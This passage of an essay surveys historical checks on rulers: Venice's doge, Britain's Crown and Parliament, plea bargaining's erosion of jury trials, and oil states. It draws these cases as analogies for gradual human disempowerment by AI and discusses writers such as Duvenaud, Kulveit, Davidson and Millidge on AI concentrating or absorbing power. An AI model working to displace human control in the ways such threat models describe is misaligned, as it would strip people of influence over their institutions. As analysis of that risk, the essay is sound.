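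The new nobility then closed off the best trade. From the 1320s the state owned the galleys that carried the most valuable goods, and only nobles could bid to operate them. A law of 1324 barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth. The *colleganza*, a contract in which an investor paid for a travelling merchant's voyage and the two shared the profit, had allowed people with little money to enter long-distance trade. Puga and Trefler examined 381 surviving examples. Commoners took part in 51% of those from 1241 to 1261 and 27% of those from 1310 to 1323, but in only one of the 34 after the 1324 law.

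All 34 of those later contracts came from one notary, a priest who might have had unusual clients. It is fairer to compare them with his own earlier contracts, and on that comparison the share fell from 7 of 44 to 1 of 34. That change is in the same direction, but it rests on eight contracts. The evidence that newcomers were threatening established families' seats is stronger than the evidence on how completely commoners then lost access to trade.

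Da Mosto notes that the closure did not change the doge's legal position. The nobles continued to restrain him while they shut everyone else out. Ordinary Venetians had once had the right to approve a new doge, and until 1423 officials still presented him to the crowd with the words "This is your Doge, if you like him". After that, they only announced who had won. The nobles had controlled the choice since long before 1423, so popular approval was an early case of formal survival.

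### The Council of Ten

In 1300 twelve men forced their way into the Great Council chamber, apparently to kill members and reverse the closure. The authorities hung their bodies in St Mark's Square. A larger insurrection followed in June 1310 and failed partly because a storm disrupted the rebels' communications. Historians disagree about whether its leaders opposed the closure or were pursuing personal and family feuds. Within a month of the revolt, the nobles created the Council of Ten to hunt down the rebels' supporters.

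The Ten soon took on more responsibilities, setting up their own police force in 1319. By the middle of the century they were strong enough to deal quickly with Faliero. According to Puga and Trefler, as few as 20 families controlled the council in the fourteenth century, and its membership was secret. The council had some internal limits. Del Col (2018), in *I Capi del Consiglio di dieci e l'Inquisizione nella Repubblica di Venezia*, describes one-year terms and three heads chosen in rotation. The council later grew, and from 1529 it had 31 members, including the doge and his six councillors.

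The Ten had the power to execute a doge, but they could also choose not to act against one. In 1625 Renier Zeno, one of the heads of the Ten, publicly rebuked Doge Giovanni Corner for breaking his oath to benefit his family. One of Corner's sons had become bishop of Bergamo. Blanton, Feinman and colleagues (2024), in *Political Collapse*, report that the governing council refused to remove Corner and responded to criticism by asserting more authority. They think this started a rapid breakdown of Venetian government, which is hard to accept because the republic lasted another 172 years. The affair is better evidence that the Ten enforced the rules selectively when the offender was one of their own and did not threaten noble rule.

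### Why the limits lasted

Smith and Al-Bawwab (2016), in *Constraining Elites*, argue that the nobles' limits were self-enforcing because nobles had reasons to watch and restrain one another. A doge who made his office hereditary would have ended every other family's chance of holding it. González de Lara (2013), in *The Administrative Foundations of Constitutionalism*, makes the related argument that narrow powers and close supervision left lesser officials little room for abuse. The nobles' reasons for restraining one another explain the response to Faliero well, and also explain why they showed much less concern for people outside their circle.

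Shared gains from trade gave the families something to lose from a civil war, but those gains cannot explain the whole period. Andreas Lingg's *cultures of decline and the price of freedom*, in HSG Focus, describes how many nobles withdrew from trade and public life in the sixteenth century and put their money into land. The limits on the doge lasted more than two hundred years after that, so trade may have mattered more for creating them than for keeping them.

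Geography has a similar problem as an explanation. Puga and Trefler suggest that the lagoon discouraged farming and pushed Venetians into seaborne trade, which required cooperation. But the lagoon was also there before 1032, when a few families passed the office of doge among themselves.

Regular renewal fits the timing better, because it began with the early oaths and continued to the end. But nobles who could agree on new terms dozens of times must already have cooperated fairly well, so renewal may be partly a result of Venice's stability rather than a cause of it. Venice is also a single, unusual case, so it can't settle the question. Blanton and colleagues compared 30 premodern states and found that the better-governed ones kept their main policies for 166 years on average, against 152 for the more autocratic ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

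Whatever the mix of causes, the people who defended the limits could withhold services the doge needed. He relied on nobles to run his councils and command his ships. He also relied on ordinary Venetians as sailors, shipbuilders and taxpayers, yet they remained shut out of government for five centuries. Being needed did bring them food supplies, poor relief and other public services on a scale unusual in Europe. Venice's case supports Kulveit and colleagues' view that rulers look after people they depend on, but it also shows that rulers can depend on people without giving them a vote. The difference between being looked after and having a vote matters if a small group comes to control AI.

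### The surrender of 1797

The republic ended when the Great Council surrendered to Napoleon Bonaparte in May 1797. *The Political, Economic, and Military Decline of Venice Leading Up to 1797* (FitzSimons, 2013) describes the long decline of both the nobility and the economy before the surrender. Conquest ended both the republic and its limits on the doge, which no doge had managed to repeal or escape.

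It is less clear how much the limits still mattered by then. Two councillors accompanied Francesco Morosini, doge from 1688 to 1694, when he left Venice to take military command, so at least some of the old supervision still worked. But the last open clash in Da Mosto's account is the rejected election of 1676. Later doges may have obeyed their oaths, or the office may have become too weak to be worth abusing.

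## The British Crown and Parliament: a lasting check and a veto lost through disuse

Venetian nobles revised the doge's oath whenever a doge died, about once every seven years. After 1689 the English Parliament checked its monarchs more often. It granted important taxes and the legal power to discipline an army only for limited periods, so the Crown had to keep asking for renewals. Parliament still sets these limits. Over the same three centuries, the monarch's own check on Parliament, the right to refuse assent to a bill, fell out of use, although nobody repealed it.

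### Taxes that ran out

Parliament claimed control of taxation long before 1689, but kings found ways round it. In 1628 Charles I accepted a declaration against taxing without Parliament's consent, but kept collecting customs duties that Parliament had not granted. He governed without a Parliament from 1629 to 1640, partly by extending ship money, an old levy on coastal areas, to the whole country. Charles II took secret subsidies from Louis XIV of France. In 1685 Parliament weakened its position by granting James II his main taxes for life. Growing trade made these taxes worth more than expected, and James sent Parliament away that November and never met it again.

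James II fled in 1688, after William of Orange invaded. The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal for the Crown to raise money, or keep an army in peacetime, without Parliament's consent. Charles I had shown that such a declaration might not bind a king, but this time Parliament granted William and Mary customs revenue for only four years. War with France then cost far more than the Crown's ordinary income, and Parliament paid for much of it with taxes it voted one year at a time. Parliament has met every year since 1689, and income tax still lapses each April unless Parliament renews it.

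An expiry date on a tax changes who needs a majority in Parliament. A king who holds a tax for life can veto a bill to take it away, even if his opponents assemble a majority. If the tax expires, he has to assemble the majority himself to renew it, and a veto can't help him pass a bill. William learned this quickly. In 1693 he vetoed a bill that required regular elections, but he accepted a similar one the next year, while he was asking Parliament for war money.

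Withholding something a ruler needs, such as money, works as a check only if the ruler cannot get it elsewhere. French subsidies made Charles II less dependent on Parliament, much as oil income makes some governments less dependent on their taxpayers today.

### Whether lenders believed the new limits

In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast made the best-known case that the settlement of 1689 restrained the Crown. They started from a problem facing any powerful borrower. Lenders know that a king strong enough to enforce other people's contracts can also break his own. Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend, and in 1672 Charles II suspended repayment of much of his debt. Lenders therefore charged the Crown more or refused to lend.

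After 1689 the king needed Parliament's agreement to change the terms of a loan, and many members of Parliament were lenders or had friends who were. Parliament had also just replaced one king and could presumably replace another. If lenders found the Crown's promises more believable, the Crown should have been able to borrow more at lower interest.

North and Weingast found that Parliament's check on the Crown made lenders more willing to lend to the government. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, and to £78 million by 1750. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s, although lenders would normally charge more when a borrower's debts grow that fast.

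The main difficulty is the timing. In 2006 the economists Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh showed that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for four decades after 1689, and rose and fell with wars. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, which the English constitution can hardly explain. Some European states that protected property less well borrowed at least as cheaply as Britain. The political scientist David Stasavage added that lenders were more confident when the Whigs, who had closer ties to them, were in power.

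Parliament restrained the Crown almost immediately after 1689, as William's change of mind in 1694 shows. Lenders took much longer to trust the arrangement, and they seem to have cared about both what Parliament's powers were and who was using them.

### An army law with an end date

James II had enlarged the army and reviewed it each year at Hounslow Heath, close enough to London to worry Parliament. In 1689 a regiment mutinied against his successors, and Parliament responded with the first Mutiny Act, which let courts martial try soldiers for mutiny and desertion (Forces News, *The 300-year-old rule that maintains the legality of Britain's Armed Forces*). The Act was temporary. The Commons also began voting a yearly limit on the size of the army, according to a committee report that an MP read out in the *Draft Armed Forces Act (Continuation) Order 2018 Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2018).

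Parliament soon used these controls to change a major decision. After peace with France in 1697, William wanted to keep a large army, but Parliament made him cut it to 7,000 men in England and send home his Dutch guards. Parliament also let the Mutiny Act lapse for several years from 1698, but the small peacetime army survived without it.

Since then Parliament has made renewal less demanding.

| Period | How Parliament renewed the law on army discipline |
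|---|---|
| 1689 to 1879 | A Mutiny Act, normally every year |
| 1879 to 1955 | A permanent code, which a yearly Act kept in force |
| Since 1955 | A new Act every five years, and a yearly order in between |

Members can only accept or reject an order, not amend it as they could an Act. In July 2025 a House of Lords committee debated that year's order, with 12 contributions from six speakers, according to Westminster Brief's *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025* (2025). The check seems to survive largely as a formality.

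The five-yearly Act gives members more leverage because ministers need it and cannot simply drop the bill when members attach unwelcome amendments. The current law expires on 14 December 2026, and the bill to replace it would run to the end of 2031 (Mills, 2026, *Armed Forces Bill 2024-26*). On 27 November, seventeen days before the deadline, the Lords and Commons were still exchanging amendments (UK Parliament, 2026, *Armed Forces Bill*). The bill also covers military housing, the treatment of victims and the recall of reservists, so the deadline regularly brings a wide range of military policy back to Parliament.

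Refusing renewal altogether is a much less believable threat. The government's booklet on an earlier renewal, *Armed Forces Bill* (2016), warned that expiry would end the powers to maintain the forces "as disciplined bodies". Few members would risk that over a disagreement about housing. The expiry date matters most if a government tries to rule without Parliament, which Britain has not faced since 1689. Within about a year, that government's officers would have no legal power to punish a soldier who disobeyed.

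But a government with automated weapons would have less need for courts martial, so letting the discipline law expire would do little to restrain it. A yearly vote on money would still matter, as long as the government depended on taxes that Parliament controlled.

### The last royal veto

A bill needs the monarch's agreement, called royal assent, to become an Act. William III refused several bills in the 1690s. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse one, in March 1708, according to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*. The bill would have revived the Scottish militia, and a French fleet was then carrying James II's exiled son towards Scotland. The Globalist argues that Anne was helping Parliament undo a decision it had come to regret. If so, William was the last monarch to use the veto to defy Parliament.

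Anne's successors could usually stop a bill before it reached them. They chose the ministers, and those ministers could build a majority in the Commons with paid posts, pensions and honours. In 1783 George III let it be known that he would regard any peer who voted for a bill on the East India Company as an enemy. The Lords rejected the bill, and he dismissed the ministers who had proposed it.

This influence declined as reformers abolished many of the paid posts and parties began to organise voters. The last British monarch to dismiss a government was William IV, who in 1834 removed one that had a majority in the Commons. The new prime minister, Robert Peel, called an election, failed to win a majority and resigned within months.

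Monarchs also gave up independent income. From 1698 Parliament gave them the Civil List, a yearly income for life that paid for the royal household and much of the civil government. In 1760 George III exchanged the revenue from Crown lands for a fixed sum. The sum was too small, so he repeatedly had to ask Parliament to pay his debts. By 1830 Parliament was paying for civil government directly, and the Civil List covered little beyond the royal household.

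UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* describes the monarch as still having the right to refuse assent, but calls assent a formality. The veto still has a holder, a trigger and, in law, a sanction, but monarchs lack a reason to use it. If a king refused a bill that his ministers supported, they would probably resign, and he would have to find others who could get taxes through the same House of Commons. The election that followed would be about him. George V considered refusing assent to Irish self-government shortly before the First World War, but he eventually granted it.

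Disuse also made refusing assent more dangerous. After several generations of automatic assent, a refusal would have looked like an attack on elected government, even though it was legal.

### The Lords revive an old power

The members of Parliament who took control of taxation from the Crown were mostly landowners, and landowners dominated both Houses well into the nineteenth century. Landowners then lost much of their economic power as railways and steamships brought cheap grain from North America and British farm prices fell sharply from the 1870s. The Adam Smith Institute's *Expropriating the rich* links the fall in landed incomes to the large number of aristocrats who married American heiresses. Meanwhile, reforms in 1867 and 1884 gave most men the vote.

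In 1909 the House of Lords, where landed families still had a large majority, rejected the government's budget, which included new taxes on land and high incomes. The peers had the legal right to do this, but they had not rejected a budget for about two centuries. The government stayed in office through two elections in 1910, and George V agreed to create enough new peers to outvote the old ones if necessary. In August 1911 the Lords gave way by 131 votes to 114.

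Under the Parliament Act of 1911, the Lords could delay a bill about taxes or spending for only a month. The Commons could pass most other bills without the Lords' consent after about two years, and Parliament cut this delay to one year in 1949. The Lords kept a full veto over any bill to extend a Parliament beyond five years, so a majority in the Commons cannot use the Act to postpone an election.

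The peers lost their legal veto within two years of reviving it against a budget, while the monarch's unused veto remains in law. People have little reason to abolish a power that nobody uses. The Parliament Act still matters. In June 2026 the MP Lauren Edwards reintroduced a bill to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales, hoping to use the Act to get past the Lords if necessary, as IBTimes UK's *MP Lauren Edwards Deploys Rare Parliament Act to Bypass Lords* (2026) reported.

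### Could people become like kings?

Several writers on AI think people could end up like the British monarch, formally in charge but with little say. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, made the comparison in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He asked how kings who had once owned everything became figureheads, and why English aristocrats, despite their land and connections, mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He imagines people as the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they do not understand.

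Jan Kulveit gives the example of the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, in a comment on Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Its predecessors were collecting customs in the thirteenth century, when the king had real influence over the duties and could spend the proceeds. The authority still collects money in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer controls it.

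Beren Millidge suggests in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that landowners fell behind because factories and railways earned higher returns than farmland and could grow much faster. Most of the gains went to new firms, and landowners had no easy way to invest in them broadly. They also knew what a field would yield but not what a factory on it would earn, so they could not charge the factory owner the full value of the site.

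Millidge adds that small losses compound. If an old elite's share of the economy shrinks by 1% in each round of growth, it halves after 69 rounds. If the share halves each round, less than 1% of the original share is left after seven.

British history fits this explanation only partly. Some landowners profited greatly from industry, through coal under their estates, canals and land in growing cities. Farm incomes collapsed about a century after the first factories opened, and imported grain was a major cause. The Crown's decline fits even less well. The Crown lost control of taxation to landowners before the Industrial Revolution, while the people who did most of the productive work had no vote.

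Duvenaud's starting point is also too simple. Another commenter on Davidson's post points out that medieval kings claimed great authority but depended on nobles who could remove them.

### War, execution and obedient servants

A different commenter there objects that kings did not lose power smoothly. Parliament fought Charles I and had him executed, and James II lost his throne. France later executed Louis XVI. The commenter's explanation is that later British kings gave way politely because they knew what could happen if they refused. The AI equivalent would be violent takeovers in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in others.

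This is right about the seventeenth century, when force settled who controlled taxes and the army. But over the next century and a half, the Crown lost its veto, its choice of ministers and its separate income without a civil war over any of them. The monarch's need for money that only Parliament could grant contributed to these losses, and fear of deposition may have too. The British case therefore supports the claim that formal powers fade once their holder has lost leverage. It is much weaker evidence that leverage can disappear without a fight, which is what gradual disempowerment requires.

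Another objection is that the nobles, merchants and ministers who took power from kings wanted it for themselves, while an obedient AI system would not. One commenter on Millidge's post imagines an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Those aristocrats would probably have kept their position. Davidson similarly expects that if AI systems reliably do what people want, those who hold formal power over states and AI companies will keep it. He sees a serious risk that power will concentrate among a few people, but much less risk that everyone will lose it.

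No king ever had servants like that, so the objection seriously weakens the comparison. Kulveit responds by asking whom the AI systems would obey. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, its leaders could end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve a particular president, the country is on its way to a dictatorship. British ministers remained the king's servants in name, but they stopped following his wishes when they came to need the support of the Commons more than his. Even an AI system with no ambitions could change in a similar way if a company or agency altered whose instructions it followed.

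Neither answer is very comforting for most citizens, because an AI system that is perfectly loyal to a president or a company's owners protects only those people's influence.

### Rich, safe and out of power

Displaced monarchs and aristocrats often did well. Commenters on Millidge's post note that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and Millidge thinks many live better than their powerful ancestors did. Duvenaud's impression is that English aristocrats ended up slightly poorer, but he concedes he has no "slam-dunk" argument against people collecting a small share of a machine economy's income forever.

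Other commenters reply that people notice the royal families that survived and overlook those that fell, such as the French monarchy, the Ottoman caliphate and China's Qing dynasty. Today's British peers are also a poor sample of the old landowning class, which was far larger than the peerage. England had only 168 peers in 1707.

The survivors' comfort supports the view that people could live well after losing influence, but not the view that they would keep their influence, since Millidge predicts rich families without power. It is also weak evidence that people would be safe, because the merchants and industrialists who overtook the British aristocracy held property under the same laws and so had a reason to leave a duke's estate alone.

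## Trial by jury: a right that survives while most cases avoid it

British monarchs stopped using their veto because refusing a bill would have done them too much harm. American jurors still use their power to acquit, but very few cases now reach them.

A jury is a group of ordinary people, usually twelve, who decide whether the state has proved a criminal charge. If they acquit, the prosecution generally cannot appeal. So a government that wants to punish someone who denies a charge has to persuade people it does not employ. Jurors go home after the case, so an unwelcome verdict does not put their careers at risk.

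Judges could once punish jurors for their verdicts. In 1670 William Penn, a Quaker, was tried for unlawful assembly after he preached in a London street because the authorities had closed his meeting house. When the jurors refused to convict him, the court locked them up for two nights without food or heat, then fined them when they acquitted him. One juror, Edward Bushell, went to prison rather than pay, and challenged his detention. Chief Justice John Vaughan freed him in *Bushell's Case*, reasoning that a judge cannot know what a juror made of the evidence, and that a jury would be useless if it had to accept the judge's view of the facts. In 1688 another jury acquitted seven bishops whom James II had prosecuted for petitioning against one of his orders.

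Jurors can acquit, but they do not choose which cases reach them, because they hear a case only if the defendant pleads not guilty.

### How few convictions follow a trial

The US Constitution guarantees a jury in federal criminal trials. The Supreme Court extended the right to serious charges in state courts in 1968, and in 2020 it required state juries to be unanimous before they convict. Trials became much rarer over the same period.

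The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics* covers 66,662 federal cases from the year to September 2025. Defendants pleaded guilty in 97.7% of them, which leaves about 1,500 trials. These figures cover only sentenced defendants, so they leave out acquittals, and the tr 1,500 trials include those decided by a judge without a jury.

Immigration cases push the plea rate up. They made up more than a third of the total, and only 75 of the 25,119 went to trial. Without them, the share of cases that went to trial rises from 2.3% to about 3.5%. The U.S. Sentencing Commission counted 102 trials among 405 murder cases. Murder defendants perhaps choose trial more often because a shorter sentence for pleading guilty matters less to someone who faces decades in prison either way.

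The legal scholar Albert Alschuler collected earlier federal figures in a 1979 history of plea bargaining.

| Year | Share of federal convictions that came from guilty pleas |
|---|---|
| 1908 | About 50% |
| 1916 | 72% |
| 1925 | Almost 90% |
| 2025 | 97.7% |

The rise was uneven. According to the federal judge Jed Rakoff, 19% of federal defendants still went to trial in 1980, but fewer than 3% did by 2010.

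State courts handle far more criminal cases than federal courts, but the national figures for them are old. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 94% of state felony convictions in 2006, the last year in its series, came from guilty pleas.

### Why trials became rare

Jury trials used to be quick. The legal historian John Langbein found that in the early eighteenth century London's main criminal court, the Old Bailey, completed 12 to 20 felony trials a day. Lawyers rarely took part and there were few rules of evidence, so the court had little to gain from plea bargaining. Trials slowed down as lawyers took over and the rules multiplied. By 1968 the average felony jury trial in Los Angeles lasted about seven days. Many of the new rules protected defendants, but they also made each trial more expensive.

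Heavier caseloads gave courts another reason to avoid trials. The historian George Fisher traced early plea bargaining in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where prosecutors first bargained over liquor offences. The law fixed the penalties for these, so a prosecutor could control the sentence by dropping some of the charges. Judges became more willing to cooperate later in the nineteenth century, when lawsuits over railway and factory injuries filled their courts. In the 1920s Prohibition brought many new cases into the federal courts.

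Workload cannot fully explain why so few cases go to trial. The political scientist Milton Heumann compared busy and quiet courts in Connecticut between 1880 and 1954 and found similar trial rates in both. Even a prosecutor with time to spare can save effort, and avoid the risk of losing, by offering a shorter sentence in exchange for a guilty plea. But once courts rely on pleas, they can't easily go back to holding more trials. If the federal plea rate fell from 97.7% to 90%, the number of trials would more than quadruple, to about 6,700 a year.

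The Supreme Court accepted the practice in two cases. Robert Brady had pleaded guilty to kidnapping under a law that allowed a death sentence only if a jury recommended it, so giving up a jury removed the risk of execution. In *Brady v. United States* (1970), the Court held that his plea could be voluntary even if he made it to avoid a heavier penalty. The justices said they would have serious doubts if offers of leniency made innocent people much more likely to plead guilty, but they trusted defence lawyers and judges to prevent this.

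*Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978) went further. Paul Hayes had passed a forged cheque for $88.30 in Kentucky. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years in prison, and threatened to charge him as a habitual offender if he insisted on a trial. Hayes refused, a jury convicted him, and he received a mandatory life sentence. The Court ruled five to four that this was constitutional, because the evidence supported the heavier charge and Hayes had been free to take the offer.

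### One defendant's choice

Suppose prosecutors charge a woman with a burglary she did not commit. The evidence is thin, and her lawyer puts the chance that a jury would convict her at 25%. She would get ten years if convicted, but the prosecutor offers her two if she pleads guilty.

Her expected sentence at trial is two and a half years (0.25 × 10), which is longer than the offer. Pleading guilty also removes the risk of a ten-year sentence. If she is already in jail and would wait another six months for a trial, she loses those months even if the jury acquits her, so her expected time in jail or prison rises to almost 2.9 years.

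Ignoring the wait, a plea means less expected time in prison whenever the chance of conviction exceeds the offer divided by the sentence after trial. That threshold is 20% for her, and would have been about 17% for Hayes if a life sentence had meant 30 years in prison. Some defendants still refuse to plead guilty because they will not lie about what they did, or because a conviction would mean losing a job or the right to stay in the country. But the National Registry of Exonerations includes hundreds of people who pleaded guilty and were later cleared.

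Researchers disagree about how much pleading guilty itself reduces a sentence. Human Rights Watch reported that in 2012 federal drug offenders received an average of 16 years after a trial and 5 years and 4 months after a plea. But the two groups differ in other ways, since people who plead guilty often earn further reductions by helping prosecutors. In *Sentencing Stats Show That the Trial Penalty Is Substantially Overstated*, Hafetz and Allenbaugh (2025) argue that in most white-collar cases the gap is much smaller than critics claim, though they also quote Rakoff's view that American jury trials have undergone "virtual extinction".

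### Whether the bargain is fair

Defenders of plea bargaining see it as a trade that leaves both sides better off. The prosecutor gets a certain conviction with little effort, and the defendant gets a shorter sentence and a quicker end to the case. Victims may not have to testify, and courts can save time for cases where the facts are in dispute. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge and legal scholar, argued that the right to a trial belongs to the defendant, who should be free to exchange it for something better. A ban on bargaining would leave the innocent woman with a one-in-four chance of ten years in prison and no way to reduce that risk.

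That argument takes the ten years as given. Langbein objected, in his 1978 article *Torture and Plea Bargaining*, that the state sets the penalty for refusing as well as the reward for agreeing. He compared American courts with those of medieval Europe, where judges could convict someone of a serious crime only with two eyewitnesses or a confession. The rule protected defendants so well that courts could seldom meet it, and they turned to torture to get confessions. Langbein thought Americans had likewise made trials too elaborate for everyday use, then put pressure on defendants to give them up. He accepted that extra years in prison are far less cruel than torture, but thought the difference was one of degree.

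Langbein wanted simpler trials and pointed to West Germany, where professional and lay judges decided cases together and plea bargaining seemed absent. But German lawyers were beginning to make informal deals, especially in long and complicated cases, and in 2009 Germany passed a law to regulate such deals. Simpler trials may reduce the pressure to bargain, but Germany's experience suggests they do not remove it.

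### The attempt to restrict juries in England and Wales

Juries were already rare in England and Wales. Magistrates, most of them unpaid volunteers, deal with more than nine in ten criminal cases without a jury. Juries sit in the Crown Court, which hears the most serious charges. For offences in between, such as theft, a defendant can insist on going to the Crown Court even if the magistrates are willing to hear the case.

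In December 2025 David Lammy, then the justice secretary, announced that a judge alone would try many of these cases. The plan covered those likely to bring a sentence of under three years, according to The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026). An independent review by Brian Leveson, a retired judge, had recommended a judge sitting with two magistrates. Nearly 80,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court by February 2026, according to *Introduction of Courts and Tribunals Bill* (Lammy, 2026), a letter that accompanied the bill.

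Ministers argued mainly that trials without juries would be faster. Lord Burnett, a former head of the judiciary, told MPs that the time saved on less serious cases would be "enormous" (Hansard, 2026). The Bar Council, which represents barristers, replied that decades of under-investment and poor management had caused the backlog. Parliament's Justice Committee concluded that the government should have published firmer evidence of the time it expected to save (Scottish Legal News, *Westminster’s Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*).

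The bill passed its first main Commons vote by 304 to 203, but the Law Gazette noted that 88 Labour MPs had no recorded vote. On 4 October 2026 Lammy's successor, Alex Norris, dropped the plan for judge-alone trials, citing "the strength of feeling". The rest of the bill would still keep many cases away from juries. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) explains that courts would have the final say over where to hear a case, so defendants could no longer insist on a jury. Magistrates could pass longer sentences, and judges could try long and technical fraud cases alone. Parliament had approved judge-only fraud trials in 2003, but no government brought that power into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2012.

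The Commons held its final vote on the bill on 13 October, according to Ayes and Noes' *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026), and it then went to the Lords. In November JUSTICE, a legal charity that opposes the restrictions, was briefing peers for the report stage, one of the last chances to amend the bill.

The government had to ask Parliament to restrict juries for thousands of future defendants, which gave opponents a single bill to fight. Few of those people knew they would become defendants, but barristers were well organised and earned their living from trials. As with the organisational rights that Chilton and Versteeg studied, a group with its own resources and motives defended the check. There is no similar opposition when one defendant accepts a plea offer. English courts already cut sentences by up to a third for an early guilty plea, and this has never provoked a comparable revolt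 in Parliament.

### Giving up a check one case at a time

A defendant who pleads guilty gets the full reduction in sentence, while the loss of a trial mostly harms other people. Trials make prosecutors show their evidence in public, and acquittals discourage them from bringing similar cases. In 2012 the legal scholar Michelle Alexander considered what would happen if large numbers of American defendants jointly refused to plead guilty. The courts could not handle that many trials, so defendants as a group have considerable leverage. But they cannot easily coordinate, and a prosecutor can offer any one of them a better deal to plead guilty.

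Juries may still influence cases they never hear. If lawyers on both sides expect jurors to doubt a certain kind of evidence, plea offers in cases that rely on it should improve for defendants. In the burglary example, if jurors became half as likely to convict, the expected sentence would fall from two and a half years to fifteen months, making the two-year offer unattractive. But if the prosecutor could add a charge that doubled the sentence after trial to twenty years, the expected sentence would return to two and a half years. Jurors therefore have much less influence over plea offers when prosecutors can raise the threatened sentence, as Hayes's prosecutor did.

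Juries still matter when a defendant refuses to plea-bargain. In August 2025 a man threw a sandwich at a federal officer in Washington. A grand jury, the panel that decides whether a serious charge can go ahead, refused to indict him for a felony, and in November a trial jury acquitted him of a lesser charge.

Most American defendants gave up jury trials while the country still depended on its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A general loss of leverage of the kind Kulveit and colleagues fear therefore cannot explain the change. Trials were slow and expensive, and prosecutors could offer a quicker route that defendants had good reasons to accept. An official who has to approve hundreds of automated decisions a day has a similar reason to hurry, even with full legal power to refuse.

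## Oil states: government that does not need its people's taxes

The Venetian doge needed nobles to run his councils, and British monarchs needed Parliament to grant them taxes, but a government that sells oil can pay its bills without taxing its people much. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, put Kuwait's 1995 fuel exports at 46% of its economy, and the Kuwaiti state owned the oil. Countries like Kuwait are the closest existing test of what happens to people's influence when a state no longer depends on them for income.

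### How oil money could protect a ruler

Oil often sells for many times what it costs to pump, and economists call the surplus a rent. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a rentier state, one that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in a 1987 book. Beblawi added to the definition that the money goes directly to the state, and that only a few people help to produce it while the rest distribute or spend it. Coffee exports do not fit this definition, because growing coffee employs many people and the buyers mostly pay growers and traders, not the government. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that later writers condensed the theory into the slogan "no representation without taxation".

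Low taxes are the simplest mechanism. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the state spends its money, and the ruler does not have to bargain with them for more revenue. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to local merchants once they had oil.

Oil money also pays for patronage, such as government jobs and subsidies. Patronage can win over possible opponents, or keep them from forming independent organisations that might defend a right. A ruler can spend the rest on soldiers and police. In the 1990s the government of the Republic of Congo used an oil boom to build up its army and train a special presidential guard.

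Scholars of the Middle East, where the theory began, disagree about whether taxes lead to representation. John Waterbury pointed out that heavy taxation there had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but found little evidence that taxpayers went on to demand democracy. English taxpayers gained representation through Parliament, but that may not be the usual result of taxation.

### Ross's comparison of 113 countries

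Ross tested the theory with data from 113 countries for 1971 to 1997. The study scored each country from 0 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic) and tested whether fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted the score five years later. It controlled for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

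Fuel exports at the level of Kuwait or Nigeria were associated with a loss of about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other crops did not, which fits Beblawi's definition. Poor countries lost more than rich ones. The model predicted that a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year would fall by 0.93 points if its average income had been $800, but by only 0.16 points if it had been $8,000.

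The evidence for the mechanisms was weaker, and most of the effect of oil remained unexplained. Governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes tended to be more democratic a year later, and allowing for this reduced the effect of oil by 17%. Allowing for government spending reduced it by 7%, and allowing for military spending reduced it by 6%.

It was also unclear how much of the effect came from oil, because oil exporters differ from other countries in many ways. When Ross added a separate term for the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60%. A footnote reports a stricter test that gives each country its own baseline, to control for permanent differences such as geography or colonial history. In that test, oil had no statistically significant effect.

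### Two centuries of data

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used this stricter kind of comparison. A badly governed country may attract little industry, which leaves oil as a large share of a small economy. In that case, bad government would have caused the dependence on oil. Following the same country over time reduces this problem, so they collected data going back to 1800.

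They first checked whether democracy declined as resource income rose in 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. It seemed to in only eight. In 19, the two rose and fell together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In a larger analysis of 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with more democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. They objected that following oil countries alone cannot show what would have happened to them without oil. Many became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil changed more and faster. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the rate was more than twice as high in countries without it. Countries with less than $500 of oil income per person a year were five times as likely to become democracies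 as countries with $500 or more.

Andersen and Ross also argued that data from most of the two centuries could not test the theory. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the oil fields or forced the companies to accept worse terms. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

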